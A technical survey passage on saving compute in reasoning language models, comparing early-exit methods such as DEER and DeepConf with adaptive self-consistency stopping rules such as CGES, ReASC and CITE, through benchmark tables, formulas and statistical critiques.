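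The AIME accuracies are too noisy to interpret. Speculative decoding should leave a model's answers statistically unchanged, yet accuracy on full traces was 86.7% without it and 80.0% with it, a difference of two answers out of 30. SpecExit's headline 66% reduction is larger than any saving in the table and comes from a different model, the distilled Llama, on GSM8K.

Token savings from different papers are hard to compare, even when the model and benchmark have the same names. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both tested the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, but its accuracy with full traces was 88.6% in the first study and 81.8% in the second. Zhang and colleagues' probe saved 24% of the tokens, while in the second study DEER saved 49% and SpecExit 71%. Because the baselines differ, these figures don't establish that the probe is the weakest method.

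### Models that keep reasoning after the exit

DEER and SpecExit end a trace by inserting the marker that closes the thinking, after which the model should write its answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning in what should be the answer and later write the closing marker a second time.

| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
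| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The table shows how often this happened, averaged over five benchmarks. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model on MATH, it never happened when the model closed its own thinking. The rate was low when the exit removed less than a fifth of the full trace and rose to about 40% when it removed more than nine-tenths. The continuation was also longer when the exit had cut more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.67, so part of the text that the exit was meant to save came back in the answer, where a token count that stops at the exit misses it.

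Koh and colleagues reduced the problem by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker. On the 99 MATH questions where the distilled 14B model had resumed reasoning, this cut the average answer from 1,678 to 777 tokens. But accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, which suggests that some of the resumed reasoning was useful. On the other 401 questions, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the total number correct went from 437 to 438. Some of the change in each group may be due to chance.

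### Abandoning weak traces

Stopping a trace early makes sense only if other traces can supply an answer. Suppose 40% of a model's traces are right, and a rule stops 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones after 30% of their length. Half of all traces then finish, and 64% of those are right. If all traces would be equally long without the rule, the tokens generated per correct finished trace fall by 19%, from the equivalent of 2.5 full traces to about 2.0.

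*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) reports that correct traces often reach a confident answer early, while incorrect ones tend to run long without making progress. Stopping incorrect traces early therefore tends to save more computation.

The online version of DeepConf stops a trace as soon as its group confidence, the average token confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, falls below a limit. The limit is set using a few complete warm-up traces for the same question. For example, to keep roughly the best 10% with 16 warm-up traces, the method finds the lowest group confidence in each trace and sets the limit between the second- and third-highest of these values. The remaining traces then vote on the answer, weighted by confidence. Fu and colleagues report up to 84.7% fewer tokens than voting over full traces, though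 part of that saving comes from sampling fewer traces once the answers agree.

A limit set from two or three warm-up traces can be quite inaccurate. The rule also has the length problem that Mallappa found in DeepConf's lowest group confidence, because a trace crosses the limit exactly when its lowest value so far does. It may remove long traces partly because they are long, which would save many tokens but would be risky on problems that need a long solution. Since the score needs 2,048 tokens, the rule can do little on easy questions, where many traces end before that.

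Li, Du and colleagues also found that the part of the trace where low confidence signals an error depended on how they had trained the model. As with filtering finished traces, the main danger is that the rule removes a minority of traces that are correct but less confident before their answers are counted in the vote.

### Deciding before any thinking

The largest saving would come from skipping the trace on easy questions. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether early-exit scores can be used to decide when to do this. They gave the model a ready-made thinking block, either empty or containing a sentence stating that the thinking is finished, and computed each score from that. If the score was high enough, the model answered without a trace.

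The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. "Random" is the expected accuracy when the trace is skipped on enough randomly chosen questions to reach the same average token count.

| Rule | MATH-500: tokens | Accuracy | Random | GPQA: tokens | Accuracy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 4,100 | 93.0% | – | 8,447 | 47.5% | – |
| Never think | 781 | 78.0% | – | 688 | 19.2% | – |
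| Stated confidence | 1,776 | 82.6% | 82.5% | 4,093 | 29.3% | 31.6% |
| Agreement of trial answers (DynaSoR) | 2,993 | 89.2% | 88.0% | 4,778 | 31.3% | 34.1% |
| Trial-answer probability (DEER) | 3,912 | 93.2% | 92.2% | 8,269 | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Trial-answer entropy | 3,871 | 92.6% | 92.0% | 6,693 | 48.0% | 41.1% |

Stated confidence did no better than random on MATH-500, and both it and DynaSoR did worse than random on GPQA. DEER stayed near full accuracy mostly because it almost always chose to think. The exception was the entropy rule on GPQA, which used about a fifth fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. But the researchers chose the thresholds for DEER, entropy and the hidden-state probe by hand after seeing the results, and no method was best across models and datasets.

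The scores were also badly calibrated. The probe's ECE for this model was 0.30 on GSM8K and 0.53 on GPQA, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured at most 0.14 for probes applied to real intermediate answers from the benchmark they were trained on. The change of benchmark may explain part of the gap, because the ECE reached 0.31 when they tested one model's probes on other benchmarks. But the probe also has less information without a trace, because the hidden state reflects only the question and no attempt to solve it.

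Skipping the trace did not save tokens for the 32-billion-parameter version. On MATH-500, it used 3,550 tokens on average when told not to think and 3,462 when it thought normally. Tan, He and colleagues suspect that it started reasoning again in its answer.

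## Deciding how many traces to sample

Voting uses many full traces for every question, even when the first few already agree, so sampling fewer traces can often save more computation than stopping one trace early.

### Stopping when the lead looks safe

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed Adaptive-Consistency, which draws traces one at a time and stops once the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. If the two most common answers have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the method computes

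$$P=\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1}p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp}{\int_{0}^{1}p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp},$$

where $p$ is the leader's true share of the votes for these two answers. The formula starts by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely. Sampling ends when $P$ exceeds 0.95, or after 40 traces.

Three matching answers give 0.94 and four give 0.97, so the rule needs at least four traces. If one trace disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes, and if two traces give the same rival answer, the leading answer needs eight.

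Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets with three models without reasoning training. On average, it used 3.3 times fewer samples than a 40-sample vote, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. It used 10 samples per question with GPT-3.5 and 22 with the weaker Vicuna-13B. The rule only predicts the outcome of a longer vote, so it stops soonest when the samples agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer that the longer vote would also return.

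### A posterior over candidate answers

Vote counts give a hesitant trace the same weight as a confident one. CGES (confidence-guided early stopping), the method of Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, uses a confidence $C_t$ between 0 and 1 for each trace $t$, computed for example from its token probabilities. If $R_t$ is the trace's answer and there are $K$ candidates, the score of candidate $a$ is

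$$s_a=\prod_{t:\,R_t=a}C_t\;\prod_{t:\,R_t\neq a}\frac{1-C_t}{K-1}.$$

The formula assumes that each trace reaches the right answer with probability $C_t$ and is otherwise equally likely to reach any of the wrong ones. Dividing each candidate's score by the sum of all the scores gives its posterior probability. One candidate stands for all answers that have not appeared yet.

Suppose two traces end in 12 with confidence 0.6 each, and a third ends in 15 with confidence 0.9:

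| After trace | Posterior of 12 | Posterior of 15 | Posterior of an unseen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | – | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

After the third trace, $K$ is 3. The scores are 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 for 12, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036 for 15 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.002 for an unseen answer. A plain vote would return 12, but CGES scores 15 highest. With a threshold of 0.95, it would draw a fourth trace. If the first two traces had agreed with a confidence of 0.9 each, the posterior would have been 0.99 and CGES would have stopped after two traces.

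The table compares CGES with a vote over 16 traces and with Adaptive-Consistency. The confidence score in CGES is DeepConf's average over the lowest tenth of the token windows. A 7-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model answered the AIME and GPQA questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, which has no reasoning training, answered the rest.

| Benchmark | Vote over 16 | Adaptive-Consistency: accuracy | Traces | CGES: accuracy | Traces |
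|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 9.8 | 77.7% | 5.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0% | 48.1% | 12.4 | 47.9% | 12.4 |
| MATH500 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 7.4 | 81.0% | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.0 | 94.1% | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.1% | 62.0% | 8.6 | 61.9% | 8.3 |
| Average | 73.0% | 72.6% | 8.6 | 72.5% | 6.7 |

CGES cut the average number of traces from 16.0 to 6.7 and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. Most of that reduction does not require confidence scores, since Adaptive-Consistency needed 8.6 traces at the same accuracy. The comparison favors CGES because Aghazadeh and colleagues report results for the smallest threshold that kept accuracy within 0.2 points of the vote, which a user could not know in advance.

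They attribute the loss on GPQA to confidence scores that barely separate right answers from wrong ones, but that can't be the whole explanation. Another baseline, which stops after eight matching answers in a row, also lost 2.0 points on GPQA while drawing 15.2 of the 16 traces. Even if the other eight traces all agreed on a different answer, they could only tie with the eight matching ones, so the loss probably comes from something like tie-breaking rather than early stopping.

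### When the posterior can be trusted

Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that if CGES stops at a threshold $\gamma$, the returned answer is wrong with probability at most $1-\gamma$. The proof requires $C_t$ to be exactly the probability that the trace gives the right answer, the remaining probability to be split evenly among the wrong answers, and the right answer to be among the candidates. Reasoning models tend to violate the second condition because their traces often give the same wrong answer.

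A second result holds even when confidence is poorly calibrated. Let $\ell(c)=\ln\frac{c(K-1)}{1-c}$ be the weight that a trace with confidence $c$ adds to its answer. As the number of traces grows, CGES settles on the right answer if that answer gains more weight per trace, on average, than every wrong one. Suppose there are three candidates, and the right answer appears in 30% of traces with confidence 0.9, while a wrong one appears in 50% with confidence 0.7. The right answer gains 0.3 × 2.89 = 0.87 per trace and the wrong one 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77, so CGES recovers a minority answer that a vote would miss. If the wrong answer's confidence is 0.8, it gains 1.04, and more sampling increases CGES's confidence in the wrong answer. The result describes only the long run, so it doesn't guarantee the right answer when a run stops after three traces.

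The performance of CGES depends heavily on this condition. With a process reward model as the source of confidence, CGES needed only 1.3 traces on average on GSM8K and was 0.7 points more accurate than the vote, but on AIME its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 66.7%.

### Accepting a single confident trace

ReASC (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*) first checks whether one trace is enough. It accepts the first answer if its confidence, measured by the same DeepConf score, passes a threshold set on 128 labelled questions. The threshold is either the average confidence of correct answers or the lowest confidence above which at least 90% of answers are right, whichever is higher. A version without labels fits two overlapping bell curves to the confidence scores and treats the one with the higher average as the correct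 answers.

If the first trace fails the check, ReASC continues with Adaptive-Consistency's formula but counts each trace as $\max(1,e^{0.7z})$ votes, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its confidence exceeds the average. A trace one standard deviation above average counts as about two votes, and one two above counts as about four. This changes the meaning of the 0.95 threshold, because a single trace worth four votes already gives 0.97 even though it provides little evidence about the answers later traces will reach.

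For Gemma 3 27B on GSM8K, ReASC accepted the first answer on 61% of questions, and 98.6% of those answers were right. It used 38% less compute than Adaptive-Consistency on GSM8K and 16% less on MATH500, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. The check is less reliable for weak models. Llama 3.2 3B passed the check on only 7% of MATH500 questions, and 86% of the accepted answers were right, below the 90% target. None of the five models in the study had reasoning training. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that systematic overconfidence could undermine the method.

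Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, instead train the model to give better confidence. After each answer, they ask the model whether it is correct and read the probability of "Yes", which takes about as much compute as ten tokens. For training, they sample several answers to a question and set the target for answer $a$ to the share of the total confidence that supports it,

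$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=a}c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

If three traces answer 12 with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a fourth answers 15 with 0.6, the training targets are 0.8 for 12 and 0.2 for 15. The method needs no reference answers, but it trains the model to be highly confident in any error that its samples repeat. At test time, the system draws traces until one has a confidence above a threshold, then returns that trace's answer.

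With a budget of 16 responses per question, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, from 81.0% with a plain vote to 83.6%. Little of the gain came from the calibration training, since the same stopping rule reached 83.4% with the untrained model's confidence. The gain was smaller for the one reasoning model, a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the plain vote on two of three test sets and beat it by 0.9 points on the third. Training lowered that model's ECE on all six datasets, but its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.56 on GSM8K and from 0.79 to 0.66 on MathQA, and a rule that returns the first confident answer depends on confidence ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

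### Why repeated checks inflate error

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% error rate only if the number of samples is fixed in advance. Checking the interval after each new trace to decide whether to stop raises the error rate, as repeated checks within a single trace do.

Applying Adaptive-Consistency's test after every trace produces more false results than applying it once at the end. Suppose a model answers 12 in half of its traces and 15 in the other half, and a user tests whether 12 is the single most common answer. The two answers are tied, so any "yes" is wrong. A single test after 20 traces gives a false yes in 6% of runs. If the user tests after every trace and stops at the first yes, 6% of runs have produced a false yes by the fourth trace, 11% by the tenth and 17% by the twentieth.

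An anytime-valid guarantee limits the total chance of a mistake over all the checks, however many there are and whatever prompts the user to stop. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, obtain one by treating the evidence as a bet. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on 12 against 15 at every trace. After $N_{12}$ traces for 12 and $N_{15}$ for 15, the wealth is

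$$(1+\lambda)^{N_{12}}(1-\lambda)^{N_{15}}.$$

If 12 is no more common than 15, the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. This bound covers the whole sequence of traces, so the user can check the wealth as often as they like.

CITE averages the wealth over several values of $\lambda$ and, for a total error of 5%, requires the average to reach 60 before stopping. With a single bet of $\lambda=0.5$, twelve votes for the answer 12 and one for 15 give a wealth of 65, which is enough to stop. Adaptive-Consistency would have stopped earlier, at six votes to one.

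The model's most common answer might also be missing from a small sample. CITE therefore computes an upper limit on the share of any unseen answer and keeps sampling until a lower limit on the target answer's share exceeds it. At the 5% level, the limit on unseen answers is about 0.35 after 12 traces and 0.12 after 50. The 5% is split among three possible failures, in the bet and in each of the two limits, so the wealth must reach 60 instead of 20.

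### What CITE certifies and how many traces it takes

If $p$ is the target's share of the answers and $\delta$ its lead over the runner-up, the expected number of traces for a total error of $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order

$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\delta^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/p)}{p}.$$

Halving the lead therefore roughly quadruples the first term. The number of possible answers does not appear, so the method works for open questions.

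The number of traces CITE needed varied widely between tests. On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room decisions, it certified at least 98% of the answers from a non-thinking version of Qwen3-30B, after about 12 traces on average. In a simulation that Ota and colleagues designed to resemble a moderately uncertain language model, it needed about 234 traces, and 7% of runs had no certificate after 512. At 20,000 tokens per trace, 234 traces use about 4.7 million tokens.

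The error control mostly held. When Ota and colleagues set the target to the runner-up, false certificates appeared in at most 5.2% of runs for the worst combination of model and dataset, and in at most 1.2% for the others.

A certificate from CITE means that the target is the model's most common answer, which Ota and colleagues stress does not make it correct. If a model gives the same wrong triage score in nearly every trace, CITE will certify that score after about a dozen traces, as quickly as it would if the score were right. The certificate is still useful to anyone who has already decided to act on the model's majority answer, because more sampling would be unlikely to change that answer.

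The user must also choose the target answer before seeing the votes. Certifying whichever answer is leading requires a further correction, and Ota and colleagues leave open how many more traces that would take. A simple way to avoid the correction is to draw one trace, take its answer as the target, and test it on fresh traces.

### Using each trace's full answer distribution

A vote records one answer per trace, although the model computes a probability for every option before it chooses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, use the full set of probabilities in a betting rule called ASC-D. If trace $i$ gives options $j$ and $k$ the probabilities $\theta_{i,j}$ and $\theta_{i,k}$, a bet on $k$ against $j$ multiplies the wealth by

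$$1+\lambda(\theta_{i,k}-\theta_{i,j}).$$

Sampling stops once the leading option's wealth against every rival, averaged over several bet sizes, reaches a threshold. For four options and a 5% error rate, the threshold is again 60.

The gain depends on how much the traces agree. If every trace gives 0.55 to one option and 0.35 to another, the paper's formulas for very strict error levels imply that votes need about eight times as many traces as probabilities. If each trace gives one option a probability of 1, the probabilities add no information to the votes, so there is no gain. Finished reasoning traces are usually close to the second case.

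Huang, Zhang and colleagues report using 46% to 96% fewer traces than vote-based methods on MMLU-Redux, but they first artificially flattened Qwen3-1.7B's answer probabilities. With the original probabilities and at most 128 traces, ASC-D correctly certified the most common answer in 90.8% of runs for this model, compared with 89.3% for a version of CITE. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 56.6% and 37.5%. ASC-D needs token probabilities and a fixed list of answer options.

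### Agreement between a worded solution and a program

Traces from the same prompt often repeat the same approach, so each new one adds little information. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) alternate between a chain of thought in words and a program that a computer runs to get the answer. A chain of thought may contain an arithmetic slip such as 53 − 35 = 8, while a program calculates correctly but may divide where it should take a remainder. Since the typical errors differ, a match between the two methods is stronger evidence that the answer is correct than a match between two chains of thought.

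Their stopping rule estimates the probability that an answer is "safe", meaning that either it is correct or the full vote over 40 samples would also be wrong. They estimated the rule's inputs from 100 training questions per benchmark. For DeepSeek-R1, when one worded solution matched one program, the probability was 0.991, above the 0.975 threshold, so sampling could stop after two samples. If only one of two worded solutions matches the program, their formula gives 0.95 and sampling continues.

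Across five models and five benchmarks, the method needed 9.3 times fewer samples than the full 40, and 78.6% of questions needed only two. The 0.991 overstates how often matching answers are correct, because "safe" includes wrong answers that the full vote would also return. Both solutions come from the same model, so if it misreads the question, the program will answer the misread version and may well agree with the text. The benchmarks consisted of word problems, competition mathematics and questions about tables and financial reports, which suit programs unusually well.

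### Branching at entropy peaks

EAGer (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) starts with one trace per question and adds others only where the model seems unsure, so an easy question may finish with a single trace. At each token, it computes the entropy of the 20 most probable next tokens. If this exceeds a threshold and the question has fewer than $M$ traces, the trace splits in two, with one copy continuing from the most probable token and the other from the second most probable.

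The idea rests on a measurement by Scalena and colleagues of Qwen3-4B with 32 traces per question. They averaged the highest 0.1% of token entropies in each trace, and this average had a correlation of −0.55 with the share of the question's traces that were right. Entropy peaks therefore partly indicate how difficult a question is. They are less useful for choosing where to branch, because the model is often unsure only about wording.

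EAGer then gives the unused traces to harder questions. When the correct answers are unknown, these are the questions that reached the limit of $M$. According to the abstract, this raised Pass@k on AIME 2025 by up to 12% with 64% fewer tokens than sampling $M$ independent traces. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of its traces is right, so it doesn't measure how well a method chooses among them.

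When the correct answers are available, as in reinforcement learning, EAGer uses the extra traces for questions that don't yet have a correct one. The 37% gain in Pass@k reported in the abstract matches the result for SmolLM 3B, which rose from 53% to 73%, or about six more of the 30 problems. Qwen3-4B rose from 80% to 83%, or one more problem.

The branches also can't replace independent traces for estimating confidence. They share a prefix, and EAGer chooses the tokens they continue from instead of sampling them at random, so the fraction of branches that reach an answer does not estimate how often the model would give it.

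### Saving tokens or saving time

A fixed vote can run all its traces at once, so the user waits only for the longest one. An adaptive rule runs them one at a time, because whether to draw another depends on the answers so far. Aghazadeh and colleagues report that CGES cut the time per question by 40% to 50%, but they assume that the fixed vote also runs one trace at a time. On AIME, their timings imply about 8.5 seconds per trace, and CGES took 48 seconds for its 5.6 traces. Running 16 traces in parallel would take little more time than the longest trace, but would use nearly three times as many tokens as CGES.

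Drawing traces in small batches loses little of the savings in tokens or time. Adaptive-Consistency can't stop before its fourth trace, so running the first four in parallel wastes no tokens and cuts the minimum wait to about the time of one trace. Running the first worded solution and the first program in parallel has the same benefits.
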